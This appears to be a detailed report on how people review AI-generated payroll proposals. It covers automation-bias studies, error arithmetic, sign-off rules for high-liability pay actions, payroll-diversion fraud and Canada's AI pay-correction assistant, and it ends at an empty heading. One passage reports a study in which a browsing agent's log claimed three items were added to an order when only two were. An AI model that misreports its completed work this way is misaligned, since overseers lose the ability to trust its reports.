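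Deciding first also helps more when people have good grounds for their own answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question and then saw an AI's prediction. When the two differed, participants who were least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, while the most confident switched 35.9% of the time. This after-the-fact analysis covered only 27 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. The pattern still fits payroll review, where someone who has guessed at a start date will accept the software's date, but someone who has just read March 1 in a signed letter has a reason to keep that date.

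Reviewers may dislike the designs that help them most. In the meal experiment, people did best when the AI's suggestions were wrong if they were using the designs they trusted and preferred least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off in earlier research, and adds that too much disruption can overload people and reduce their performance. An employer that chooses the review screen its staff like best may therefore catch fewer errors.

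Prompting people to reflect has had mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), users who answered reflective questions still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested AI-written guidelines for checking an AI's answers to specialist questions on subjects such as contract law and surgery. The guidelines did not improve accuracy, and people who received them did worse in the first round than those who had none. Following the guidelines may have used up attention that people needed for the question itself. A payroll checklist item such as "verify the effective date" could have the same effect if it doesn't show the reviewer where to find the date.

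### Explanations, evidence and confidence scores

Vendors often try to help reviewers by adding an explanation of why the AI made its proposal. In the $320 case, the explanation would be clear and well written, but based on the wrong date. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning from the AI significantly increased people's reliance on its wrong suggestions, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. *From Text to Trust* (2025) compared ways of presenting AI-written analysis to people who were predicting incomes and reoffending. It found no significant differences in accuracy, or in how often people followed wrong advice or rejected good advice.

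People seem to review better when they see the evidence without the AI's conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind test in which people rated 1,918 AI-written sentences as accurate or inaccurate. Working alone, people were right 75.1% of the time, and a second AI that checked facts by searching the web was right 87.7% of the time. The researchers then gave people only the 280 sentences on which the checking AI was least confident, and accepted its verdict on the rest. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% if people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found. When people were also shown the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence score, they relied on it too much.

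Payroll reviewers may catch more errors if the screen shows the raise letter and recent payslips but hides the AI's $320 figure until they have entered a start date. The evidence has to come from outside the AI's inputs, because a reviewer who sees only the HR record the AI used will make the same error as the software.

The benefit of seeing the evidence may not last. As the raters in the DeepMind study gained practice, seeing the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them toward the AI's answer became harmful. Payroll reviewers do the same work every two weeks for years, so a screen that helps new reviewers needs to be tested again once they know the job.

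Long records of an AI agent's steps can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise an agent that used a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket contained only two. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A payroll reviewer should check the resulting payslip, because a log can record a step as completed when it failed.

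The researchers then built a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In payroll, such a screen might include the line "Assumed start of raise: February 1", so the reviewer could check the wrong date. The 12 participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy barely changed, so an employer that measured only review speed would have judged the new screen a success. When participants missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

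The evidence on confidence scores is also mixed. *First Impressions* cites research on estimating housing prices in which such scores helped people judge when to trust a model, and *Engaging with AI* found that they reduced reliance on wrong advice. In the meal experiment, however, adding a confidence prompt to the explanation made no significant difference. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gave people a lie-detection model's predictions and information on its accuracy and confidence. The people were right 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the model alone. People are generally poor at spotting lies, so this result is weak evidence of how well a payroll specialist would use a score. It does show that people can know how accurate a model is and still override it when it is right.

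A score also can't show the reviewer a mistake in the data the AI relies on. Jain and colleagues measured confidence by running their model 50 times and counting how often it gave the same verdict. A payroll tool that reads February 1 from the HR record 50 times will probably propose $320 every time, and its confidence will be close to 100%.

### Errors that never reach the reviewer

All of these designs concern items that the reviewer sees. The number of errors that get paid also depends on the items she doesn't see:

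wrong items paid = wrong items presented × (1 − catch rate) + wrong items never presented

In the worked example of 5,000 workers, the AI makes 8 wrong proposals and misses about 9 wrong payslips. The assumed catch rate of 40% is plausible. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

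| Catch rate | Wrong proposals paid | Unflagged errors paid | Total, out of about 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 9 | 13.8 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 9 | 10.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A screen design that doubled the catch rate from 40% to 80% would be remarkable, but it would prevent only 3.2 errors per run. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), discussing AI in public services, points out that no matter how competent reviewers are, human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach them.

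The employer can't learn about the 9 unflagged errors from the exception list, so it has to check some payslips that the software didn't flag. It should choose these at random. If a manager picks payslips that look odd to her, she will tend to pick ones with the kinds of problems she already knows about, which the software may also check for.

A small random sample will not do much to clean up the current run. If the reviewer checks 20 unflagged payslips each time and 0.2% are wrong, she will find about one error a year. She is much more likely to discover a mistake that affects many people. Suppose a faulty overtime rule underpays 3% of the workers whom the software never flags. A sample of 20 then has a 46% chance of including at least one of them, and over four runs the chance rises to about 91%. Finding one is enough to fix the rule for everyone, provided that she checks the payslip against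 the contract and the law rather than against the software's own settings. (Estimating the error rate itself takes a much larger sample.)

Each month, U.S. states draw a random sample of households in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food assistance program. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information. This lets them find errors that the original file doesn't show, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In payroll, the equivalent is to ask a worker or her supervisor what hours she worked, because recalculating pay from the timesheet would not reveal a shift missing from it.

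*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used these records to simulate staff checking cases before benefits went out. Of the jurisdictions studied, 27 had error rates of at least 6%, the level at which states will soon have to pay part of the cost of benefits. In the simulation, reviewing only the problems flagged by an AI brought 19 of them below 6%. Checking the flags and then searching unflagged cases, starting with those a statistical model rated riskiest, brought 26 below 6%. A search guided only by the risk model brought 25 below 6%, but typically cost about seven times as much as the combined approach.

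These results depend on assumed rates, since nobody has yet tested such an AI on real SNAP files. Chohlas-Wood assumes that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an unguided check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. The 80% looks optimistic compared with most catch rates in experiments, although a flag that points to a specific discrepancy should be easier to check than a finished recommendation. AI flags alone brought 14 to 27 jurisdictions below the limit, depending on which types of errors he assumed AI could detect.

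Checking the unflagged cases that a risk model ranks as riskiest corrects more errors per hour than checking a random sample, but it tends to miss the kinds of errors that the model's builders overlooked. A payroll department with any time to spare should do both.

### Fewer items, more time for each

The reviewer has to do all of this in four hours. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced staff needed just under 5 minutes per case to check only income, and about 7.5 minutes for a broader review. At those speeds, a reviewer could complete about 48 income checks or 32 broader reviews in four hours, far fewer than 400.

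Shortening the list gives the reviewer more time for each item but may leave out some errors. With 400 proposals and a catch rate of 40%, she stops an average of 3.2 of the 8 wrong ones. Suppose the employer selects 100 for review, which gives her 2 minutes and 24 seconds each, and the extra time raises her catch rate to 70%. She then stops 4.2 wrong proposals if the selection includes 6 of them, but only 2.8 if it includes 4. The selection must include at least 5 of the 8 for her to stop more than before, and a random selection of 100 would include about 2. The 70% is a guess, and if the extra time doesn't improve her catch rate, shortening the list can only reduce the number of errors she stops.

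Selecting items for review by the AI's confidence can miss many of its errors. The DeepMind researchers sent people the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, which made sense because the AI was right on only 60.5% of them, compared with 71.3% for people. But the published accuracy figures imply that the AI was also wrong on about 125 of the other 1,638 sentences, which nobody reviewed. Those were more than half of its errors. A payroll tool that selected items this way would probably leave the $320 back payment off the reviewer's list.

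A better first step is to remove work that doesn't need human judgment. If the employer stores the approved start date of each raise as data, a fixed rule can compare it with the HR record and stop the $320 error before the payroll run. The PCAOB generally expects automated controls like this to carry less risk than manual ones, as long as the company controls its computer systems well. If the start date exists only in a scanned letter, software has to read the letter and may misread it, so a person should still check the doubtful cases.

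The reviewer can also check related proposals together. If a calculation engine produced 150 of the 400 proposals from one increase in the minimum wage, she can check the new rate, the start date and the list of affected workers, then recalculate a few payslips. Half an hour on that group would leave 50 seconds instead of 36 for each of the other 250. Grouping doesn't work for proposals that a language model wrote one at a time, because one correct proposal is little evidence that the next is correct.

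The employer still has to decide what to do with proposals that nobody reviews. Holding them all until the next run would delay many correct payments. Paying them without review may be sensible for small corrections in the worker's favor, but those decisions are then automated, and the employer may owe workers the notices the law requires for them. These proposals should go into the random sample along with the unflagged payslips, since some of the 8 wrong ones are probably among them.

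## Which pay actions need stricter sign-off

A reviewer who has four hours for 400 proposals can't examine them all closely. It is better to choose which ones to examine by how serious a mistake would be, since the AI's confidence is a poor guide. The seriousness depends on how much money is at stake, whether the employer can get it back, what penalties the law adds, and what happens to the worker until the mistake is fixed. A high-liability action is a pay action where a mistake would be costly, hard to reverse or unlawful.

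These considerations can conflict. A late tax deposit for 5,000 workers may involve millions of dollars, but the employer can still make the deposit and pay a penalty. If a thief steals one worker's paycheck, the amount may be less than $2,000, but the thief can empty the account within hours and the worker may miss her rent.

### Eight actions in order

The order in this table is a judgment; no law sets it. It gives most weight to irreversible losses and harm to workers. "Draft" means the AI prepares a calculation or paperwork, "recommend" means it also proposes a decision, and "execute" means it acts without waiting for a person.

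| Action, strictest first | Who approves | Evidence required | What the AI may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of bank details | A payroll specialist, plus a second person who checks that the confirmation took place | The worker's confirmation, through contact details on file before the request | Draft; it may also hold a suspicious change |
| Recovery of an overpayment | Payroll manager, plus someone who knows the local wage law | Proof of the overpayment, notice to the worker, and her written agreement where the law requires it | Draft |
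| Employee or contractor status | HR and a lawyer or outside adviser | The contract, and accounts from the worker and her manager of how she works | Draft a summary of the facts |
| Overtime exemption | HR and someone trained in wage law | Salary, actual duties and usual hours | Draft a summary of the facts |
| Final pay | Payroll manager | Last timesheet, leave balance, leaving date and legal deadline | Recommend |
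| Court-ordered deduction | Payroll specialist, for each new or changed order | The order itself and a calculation of the legal limit | Recommend the setup; fixed rules may execute the repeats |
| Tax deposit | Finance manager, who approves the process and any exception | Payroll register matched to the deposit, and the bank's confirmation | Fixed rules may execute on schedule; only a person may stop or reduce it |
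| Off-cycle payment | Someone who did not request it; two people above a set amount | The reason, and proof that no regular run has paid or will pay the same money | Recommend |

A single payment can involve more than one of these actions. Off-cycle payments are last because they usually top up somebody's pay, but one that goes to a bank account added yesterday needs the checks in the first row. Small employers may have no lawyer or second manager, so an outside accountant could stand in for the few decisions that need one.

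The limits on status and exemption should still allow an AI to flag an existing classification for review, since it could notice that an employer has misclassified someone. Letting it propose the correct classification is dangerous because payroll data lacks most of the facts that decide the question, so the reviewer would start from a guess.

### Wages and classification

The US Fair Labor Standards Act requires most employers to pay a minimum wage, and time and a half for hours beyond 40 in a week. An employer that breaks either rule owes the missing wages, an equal amount in damages, and the worker's reasonable legal fees. These remedies don't cover every payroll error. A worker on $30 an hour who isn't paid for two non-overtime hours will usually still average more than the federal minimum wage for the week, so she has to rely on her contract or state law.

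Salaried employees are exempt from overtime only if their pay and actual duties meet legal tests, whatever their job title. Suppose software proposes exempting a supervisor who earns $1,000 for a 40-hour week but usually works 45. If she doesn't qualify, the employer underpays her by $187.50 a week (five hours at $37.50). She can normally claim two years of back pay, which comes to $19,500, or $39,000 after doubling. A willful violation extends the period to three years.

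Classifying a worker as a contractor is riskier still because it removes overtime, tax withholding and the employer's share of payroll taxes at once. The legal tests depend on how the work is done, including who controls it and whether the worker really runs her own business. California presumes that she is an employee unless the hiring business proves three conditions. Software can find clues in invoices and contracts, but an invoice doesn't show who sets her hours.

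Since January 1, 2025, intentionally underpaying workers has been a criminal offence for employers under Australia's Fair Work Act, and individuals face up to ten years in prison. Honest mistakes are not crimes under this provision, though the employer still owes the money and may face civil penalties.

In the UK, the Employment Rights Act 1996 bars deductions from wages unless legislation or the contract allows them, or the worker has agreed in writing beforehand. It exempts deductions that recover overpaid wages, so British employers have far more freedom to make them than employers in some US states.

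### Court orders and tax deposits

US federal law limits how much of a worker's wages a court can order an employer to send to a creditor. For ordinary debts, the weekly limit is the lesser of 25% of disposable earnings and the amount by which those earnings exceed 30 times the federal hourly minimum wage. Disposable earnings are what remains after legally required deductions, such as taxes.

The worker from the first payslip example earned $2,225 in two weeks and paid $380.21 in tax, so her disposable earnings were $1,844.79 and the 25% garnishment limit is $461.20. An AI that took 25% of gross pay would deduct $556.25, which is $95.05 too much. If it instead subtracted her voluntary union dues along with tax before calculating the limit, it would deduct $10 too little. Child support has different limits, from 50% to 65%, and some states protect more of a worker's pay.

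A person should read each new wage-withholding order and check how the software has classified it. After that, a calculation engine can apply the formula every two weeks more reliably than a reviewer can. Leaving the order out of the pay run is a mistake, because an employer that fails to withhold child support after proper notice can itself owe the missed amount.

Tax deposits are unusual because the main risk is paying late. If each of the 5,000 workers had $380.21 withheld, the employer would be holding about $1.9 million of their tax, and its own share of Social Security and Medicare would bring the deposit to about $2.75 million. An employer that accumulates $100,000 or more in these taxes must deposit the money by the next business day. The penalty for a deposit up to five days late is 2%, or roughly $55,000 in this example. Requiring approval could make the deposit late if the approver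 is on vacation, so it is safer for the software to pay on schedule and for a person to check that the bank has confirmed the payment.

Under section 6672 of the US tax code, a responsible person who willfully fails to hand over withheld tax can also personally owe a penalty equal to the whole amount. In this example, that is the $1.9 million withheld from workers' pay, since the provision doesn't cover the employer's share.

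### Is relying on software or a reviewer a defense?

An employer usually cannot avoid a wage claim by blaming its software. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, a court may reduce or refuse the extra damages that double the award if the employer proves that it acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds to think it was complying, but the employer still owes the wages. Testing the software's overtime rule against the law and giving a trained reviewer the records is much stronger evidence of this than buying a well-known product. The Act also protects employers that relied in good faith on certain written rulings from the federal wage administrator, which do not include a vendor's help page.

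Tax law is similarly strict about deadlines. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), the Supreme Court held that relying on a lawyer to file a return does not excuse a taxpayer for filing it late. The case concerned an estate tax return, but the reasoning extends easily to an employer that relied on its payroll provider to make a deposit. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds employers responsible for deposits they have outsourced.

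Personal liability for withheld tax depends on authority and knowledge. A clerk who only carries out orders is normally not a responsible person, and an honest oversight isn't willful. A finance manager who learns that the deposit failed and pays suppliers first is at serious risk of personal liability. The authority a reviewer needs for her approval to be meaningful can also help make her liable, which creates an awkward incentive. Employers should expect good candidates to ask about this liability before accepting the role.

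The UK comes closest to excusing a software error. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a shortfall caused by an error in computing gross pay does not count as an unlawful deduction, although the worker can still claim the money under her contract. The exception covers calculation errors but not deliberate decisions based on a misreading of the contract. A reviewer who studies and approves a proposal to remove overtime has arguably made such a decision.

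In Australia, underpaying someone through an unnoticed error is not a crime, but an employer that keeps using a tool after learning that it underpays people is in a much worse legal position. Complaints and rejected pay proposals are legal evidence as well as feedback, because they can show when the employer found out.

### Stolen paychecks

In payroll diversion, a thief redirects a worker's wages to an account the thief controls. The amount, hours and tax on the payslip are all correct, so recalculating the pay won't reveal the theft. The employer generally still owes the worker her wages and may have to pay twice.

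The scale of payroll diversion is uncertain. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints and $3.05 billion in losses from business email compromise, in which criminals use fake or hijacked email accounts to redirect payments. Its tables don't list payroll separately. The average loss of about $123,000 per complaint is far above any normal paycheck, so most of that money was probably not wages. A September 2019 FBI notice counted 1,053 payroll diversion complaints over 18 months, with an average loss of $7,904.

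In October 2025, Microsoft described a payroll theft campaign in which criminals took over 11 accounts at three US universities and used them to send phishing emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. They tricked some victims into giving up their login codes, then changed the bank details in the victims' Workday profiles. They also set the victims' mailboxes to delete Workday's warnings and registered their own phone numbers to receive future login codes.

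The second campaign, which Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* reported in April 2026, targeted workers in Canada. Victims searched for "Office 365" and landed on a fake sign-in page that stole their live session. The thieves then wrote to HR from the worker's real mailbox with the subject line "Question about direct deposit". A mailbox rule hid any reply containing "direct deposit" or "bank". In one case, HR replied with instructions for changing the account. The thief signed in to Workday, followed them, and received the worker's next paycheck.

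A second approver would not have helped much, because they would have seen the same request from the worker's real account and the same properly completed form. A reply to the email would have reached only the thief.

Calling the worker on a number that HR held before the request adds information that the thief doesn't control. The number should not come from the request or have been changed recently. AFP (2026), a trade association for corporate finance staff, quotes a company whose accounts department called to confirm new bank details, but used the number in the fraudster's email. Luckily, its system failed to save the new details, and when the company later wired money to the fraudster, the bank returned it.

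Confirming a change by phone can also fail, because a thief can take over the worker's number or the worker may not answer before the deadline. If the old account is still open, the employer can keep paying into it until the worker confirms the change. It can also ask a manager who knows the worker to confirm in person, delay the change by one pay run, and notify the worker by text as well as email. After the university thefts, a Workday spokesperson told The Record that customers should add extra steps for sensitive changes such as payroll and use login methods that resist phishing.

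These delays annoy workers who really have changed banks, but theft is hard to undo. The FBI tried to freeze the money in 3,900 fraud cases in 2025 and stopped 58% of the $1.16 billion involved. Those were cases in which victims reported quickly enough for the bureau to act, and a worker whose warnings have disappeared may notice only on payday. In the AFP survey, 24% of smaller organizations that had suffered payments fraud recovered none of the lost money. (AFP counts annual revenue below $1 billion as smaller.)

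### The 2026 payment rules

Most direct deposits in the United States travel through the ACH network, and an organization called Nacha sets its rules. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* sets out new duties to look for payments that are unauthorized or based on false pretenses, a term that includes payroll impersonation. The duties took effect for the largest senders on March 20, 2026, and for everyone else on June 19. Because June 19 was a federal holiday, the practical deadline for the second group was Monday, June 22. Any business that pays wages by direct deposit must now have a monitoring process suited to its risks and review it at least once a year.

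The rules are flexible, perhaps too flexible. Employers don't have to examine every payment, or any payment before the money leaves. Nacha cites controls on changes to payroll payment instructions as one example of a suitable procedure, but doesn't require a phone call or a second approver. UniBank, which processes such payments, advises customers to use dual control "where appropriate".

Banks that receive payments also have monitoring duties. They might notice several workers' wages arriving in one new account, which an employer could miss if it employs only one of those workers. According to UCB's *2026 Nacha Rule Updates*, wage payments must now carry the description "PAYROLL", which should make that pattern easier to spot. These rules do not change who bears the loss under existing law, so an employer that follows them may still have to pay a worker again.

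### What a second approver adds

Dual approval works best when the second reviewer can find errors the first one missed. In the worked example, a first reviewer who catches 40% of the 8 wrong proposals leaves 4.8. Adding a second reviewer takes four extra paid hours, however independently she works. If she works independently and also catches 40% of the remaining errors, she stops 1.92 and leaves 2.88. If she mostly defers to her colleague and catches 10%, she stops 0.48 and leaves 4.32.

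Even 2.88 remaining errors is an optimistic estimate, because the first reviewer will tend to catch the easy ones. The 4.8 left for the second reviewer are then harder than average, and a colleague who would catch 40% of all 8 may catch a smaller share of them.

A second signature can also make the first reviewer less careful. Suppose there are 8 errors, and her catch rate falls from 40% to 25% because she expects someone else to look. She now leaves 6 errors, and a second reviewer who catches 10% of those reduces them to 5.4, which is still more than the 4.8 that one careful reviewer would have left. With such a weak second reviewer, dual approval leaves more errors than one careful review once the first reviewer's catch rate drops below a third.

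Employers can make the second review more independent by hiding the first reviewer's decision and giving the second person a different task. For a bank change, one person could process the request while the other phones to confirm it. For an overpayment, one could check the amount and the other whether the law allows the deduction. Both should report to managers who won't punish them for holding up a payment. Reserving the second review for a short list of actions makes it feasible. In four hours, a second reviewer could spend 12 minutes on each of 20 high-liability actions, but only 36 seconds on each of 400 proposals.

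Dual approval was originally a defense against dishonest insiders, and it still makes theft harder for an employee acting alone. But among organizations in the AFP survey that experienced payments fraud, 70% named fraudulent email as a source and only 3% named an insider. The survey covered payments between businesses, and insiders may be better at avoiding detection. Even so, an employer whose only protection is a second approval has prepared for the less common kind of fraud. Another respondent described fake invoices from a supplier's hijacked mailbox that went through "with all approval steps".

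### How vendors draw the line

Paychex groups payroll tasks into four tiers by what a mistake would cost and whether anyone can correct it before it reaches a worker or regulator. In the first tier, the AI acts alone on tasks such as resolving duplicate payments and missing time entries. In the second, the AI acts and a person reviews the results. In the third, a person must approve actions such as tax filings, off-cycle payments and retroactive pay changes. In the fourth, the AI only gathers information, and a person makes decisions such as those on final paychecks for terminated employees and executive pay changes.

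The structure is sensible, but some placements are odd. Garnishment updates are in the third tier, while handling wage garnishments is in the fourth. Bank details aren't listed by name, though they may fall under "manual adjustments to employee records" in the third. One of the suggested alarms, for pay more than 10% outside a worker's normal range, would miss payroll diversion because the thief takes the worker's usual pay.

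The first tier also carries some risk. If a worker forgets to clock out, the hours the software fills in determine her pay. Paychex calls such errors fully reversible, but that is true only if somebody notices them. Automatically asking the worker when she left is safe, but automatically filling in the scheduled end of her shift can underpay her if she often stays late.

Paychex allows tasks to move to a lighter tier after "several consistent pay cycles", which is too little evidence for rare actions. Suppose an employer makes ten off-cycle payments in each run and sees no mistakes in four runs. A tool that gets 5% of such payments wrong would still have about a 13% chance of getting all 40 right. A run of successes also doesn't show whether the next mistake will cost $20 or $20,000.

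Payslip, which sells software for managing payroll across countries, wants mandatory human approval for material actions that affect pay, statutory reporting, accounting records or payments. It doesn't define "material" or rank the actions. Almost everything in payroll affects pay, so an employer that applied the rule literally would again have to approve 400 items in four hours.

### Actions to leave to automatic checks

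Some work needs no human approval at all:

- rejecting a bank account number with the wrong number of digits;
- blocking a payment file that the bank has already received;
- checking that a deduction stays below its legal limit;
- reminding a worker to fill in a missing clock-out time;
- paying a small correction in the worker's favor, when fixed rules calculate it from hours that someone has already approved.

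The first four only compare records, stop something or ask a question. The last one pays out money, so it needs more justification. Suppose 250 of the 400 proposals are small corrections of this kind, averaging $15, and 2% are wrong, which makes five errors worth about $75 in total. Reviewing all 250 at 36 seconds each takes two and a half hours, which costs $100 if the reviewer earns $40 an hour. Even a reviewer who caught every error would cost more than she saved. If the software pays these corrections automatically, she can spend 96 seconds instead of 36 on each of the other 150 proposals.

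There are good reasons to hesitate before letting pay changes below a set threshold skip human approval. Small errors can repeat, and a $15 error in every biweekly run comes to $390 over a year. A dishonest employee who learns the threshold can stay just below it. Wood's *AI in Payroll* quotes a consultant, Rob Lowe, who wants a person to verify files even when the AI handles only repetitive tasks, so that everything gets a second check. Removing the person may also bring the decision under the legal rules on automated processing.

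An employer can reasonably automate small corrections that increase pay if it limits both the size of each correction and the total per worker, tells workers about every change, and checks a random sample afterward. Corrections that reduce pay should still require human approval, because a worker can return an extra $15 later without much trouble, but losing $15 may cost her a bank fee.

### Taking $1,800 from a leaver

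Suppose a worker on $30 an hour leaves after working 70 hours in her last pay period, so her final pay is $2,100 before tax. The AI detects that the previous run paid her for 60 hours of unpaid leave. It proposes deducting $1,800 and paying her $300, which is about $4.29 for each hour she worked.

The reviewer should check the leave request first, because the worker owes nothing if a manager approved the leave as paid. If the records confirm the mistake, the reviewer should then check how much she actually received. If the employer withheld $137.70 for Social Security and Medicare and $180 in income tax from the $1,800, she took home $1,482.30. Subtracting the full $1,800 from her take-home pay would make her repay $317.70 that went to the IRS. If she repays in the same tax year, the employer can correct the tax itself and ask only for the $1,482.30, but different rules apply to repayment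 in a later year.

Whether an employer may deduct an overpayment from an employee's pay depends on where the employee works. The US Department of Labor has generally treated an overpayment like an advance on wages that the employer can take back, but state rules can be stricter.

| Place | Can the employer take the $1,800 from her final pay? |
|---|---|
| California | No. Courts there have stopped employers from settling debts out of final wages on their own authority. |
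| New York | Only for a recent clerical error, after notice, and if her final pay after other deductions is at least $1,800. |
| UK (same amounts in pounds) | Generally yes, without her consent, if the overpayment is real. |
| Australia | Generally only with her written agreement. |

In New York, $400 of withholding would leave her with $1,700, which is less than the overpayment. The employer could then deduct no more than 12.5% of her gross pay, or $262.50, and would have to give three weeks' notice, which may run past her final payday.

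In California, an employer that willfully withholds final wages can owe a day's pay for each day of delay, up to 30 days. For an employee who earns $210 for a seven-hour day, the penalty could reach $6,300, on top of the $1,800 the employer would have to give back. An employer with a genuine legal dispute can avoid the penalty, but having followed the software's proposal is unlikely to count as one.

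The payroll manager should therefore reject the deduction in California and approve the full $2,100 on time. The AI can draft a letter that explains the mistake, attaches the leave record and offers to let the worker repay $1,482.30 in installments. The worker might refuse, and suing a former employee over that amount may not be worth the legal fees.

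## A government case: Canada's AI assistant for pay corrections

Employers rarely publish what the people who approve AI payroll corrections can see, or how often they disagree with the software. Canada's federal government publishes more than most. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to assess the risks of software that makes or supports decisions about people, and to release the results. One of these assessments covers an AI assistant that recommends corrections to public servants' pay, so outsiders can compare what the government promised about human review with what it later reported.

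### The Phoenix backlog

In 2016 Canada launched a payroll system called Phoenix while moving the pay work of dozens of departments to a single Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Problems soon appeared in overtime, shift work, transfers between departments and acting pay, the higher rate an employee earns while temporarily doing a more senior job. Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs the Pay Centre, attributes the failure to underestimating how hard it would be to introduce the system and centralize pay work at the same time, in its briefing package for a parliamentary hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026).

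The number of transactions waiting at the Pay Centre peaked in January 2018 and had fallen by 65% by March 25, 2026. On that date 206,000 were still waiting, 92,000 of them for more than a year. Not all of these were mistakes. About 65,000 were general inquiries or had no effect on anyone's pay, and 137,000 were financial.

The government plans to replace Phoenix with a system called Dayforce and doesn't want to carry old errors into it. The first organization will switch in July 2027, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2026), the transcript of a March briefing for public servants. The department had promised to process 102,600 backlog cases between April 2025 and June 2026, so its staff have a strong reason to close cases quickly.

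### How the assistant handles an acting-pay case

In a May statement, Public Services and Procurement Canada (2024) said it had briefly tested an outside AI tool called mPersona. The department was also developing its own assistant. It began testing a prototype on synthetic data in April 2024 and on real pay data in August, according to its open-data record *GC HR and Pay* (2024).

The August version of Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* describes the assistant most fully, as a tool for cases more than a year old, beginning with acting pay. Suppose an employee spent four months acting in a position classified as AS-03 and is still waiting for the extra pay. Automated queries extract the relevant data from Phoenix, leaving out details such as her name and date of birth. The AI compares her classification and salary step with the collective agreement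 and other approved rules. If they don't match, it shows a compensation adviser (the Pay Centre's term for a payroll specialist) the salary under the agreement and the salary in Phoenix.

The assistant also summarizes the case and lists the steps behind its recommendation. The adviser can check and correct the analysis before deciding what to do, and the assistant never takes action itself.

The assistant finds the relevant rule for advisers, who had told the department that looking up information by hand was a main obstacle to reducing the backlog. But the comparison mainly finds conflicts between Phoenix and the pay rules, so it could miss a wrong start date. With the backdated raise, for example, the employee would lose a month of extra pay if her own department entered April 1 instead of March 1. The department itself attributes most of the remaining pay errors to HR actions entered late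 or incorrectly.

The document that authorized the acting assignment would show the right date, but the assessment doesn't list it among the inputs or describe what the adviser's screen shows. According to the assessment, the system will analyze text files and images, so the AI may be able to read such paperwork. The list of steps is a weaker safeguard because it can look reasonable even when the result is wrong.

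### What the impact assessment promises

The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns points for risk and places a system at one of four impact levels. The assistant received 54 points, reduced to 46 because of its safeguards, and was rated Level 2. The department said in the questionnaire that it would automate no decisions and that advisers would assess each case themselves. The standard requirements for Level 2 are looser and allow decisions to "be rendered without direct human involvement."

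These statements are compatible because the standard text sets a minimum for every Level 2 system rather than describing this one. The directive requires a person to make the final decision only at the two higher levels, so the adviser's role at Level 2 depends on the department's own design. If the department later let the assistant close some cases alone, it would have to update the assessment, but it would not break the Level 2 rule on human involvement.

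Questions about data, such as its security classification and the number of sources, account for 31 of the questionnaire's 54 points. Questions about the effects on people and the environment, how long effects last, and whether they are reversible account for only 9.

The department rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact". It cited cost savings and the cases the assistant would help resolve, but didn't consider what happens to someone who receives a wrong correction. It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate, but its explanation was about advisers, who would have less dull work. Elsewhere on the form it described its clients as particularly vulnerable. Raising the economic rating to moderate would have added only one point, so it probably wouldn't have changed the level by itself.

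The department also expected the effects of a decision to be brief and probably reversible, because an adviser can amend an incorrect transaction. The backlog makes this less convincing, because an employee who reports a wrong correction may have to wait in the same queue, where 45% of transactions are more than a year old.

When asked whether employees would have a recourse process to challenge a decision, the department answered "No". Public servants can still report a pay problem, and many can file a grievance, so the answer may mean only that the assistant has no separate process. But when a decision denies someone a benefit, Level 2 also requires a meaningful explanation that includes any relevant ways to challenge the decision. An employee who doesn't know that an AI recommended the figure will have trouble asking how the AI arrived at it.

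The promises about record-keeping are stronger. The department said the audit trail would record every recommendation, the version of the system that produced it and the person authorized to decide. It also promised to log when advisers overrode the assistant. If it has kept those promises, it has most of the data it needs to study how advisers respond to recommendations.

### The 22% time saving

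The August assessment reports that the assistant cut the time advisers spent on acting cases by an average of 22%. An adviser who used to finish ten cases a day could finish nearly 13. At the same error rate, she would also make 28% more wrong decisions each day.

The evidence for the 22% is thin. The figure already appeared in the April version of Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, when the assistant was running only on synthetic data, so it can't have come from the production test that began in August. The department didn't update it afterward. Neither version gives the number of cases, the original handling time or the accuracy of the results. Advisers may have saved time because they no longer had to search through documents or because they checked less. Only the first would be good news, and a time measurement can't distinguish them.

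An outside expert might have asked about this. Level 2 systems need either a peer review or a technical description published in a peer-reviewed journal, and the department must publish at least a plain-language summary. In April 2026, a copy of the open-data record listed the two 2024 assessments but no later version or peer review, although a review could have been published elsewhere.

The government has since expanded the questionnaire. A May 2024 copy of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 on safeguards, while the current edition has 65 and 41. Both assessments of the assistant used the same older version of the questionnaire.

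### From old acting cases to routine transactions

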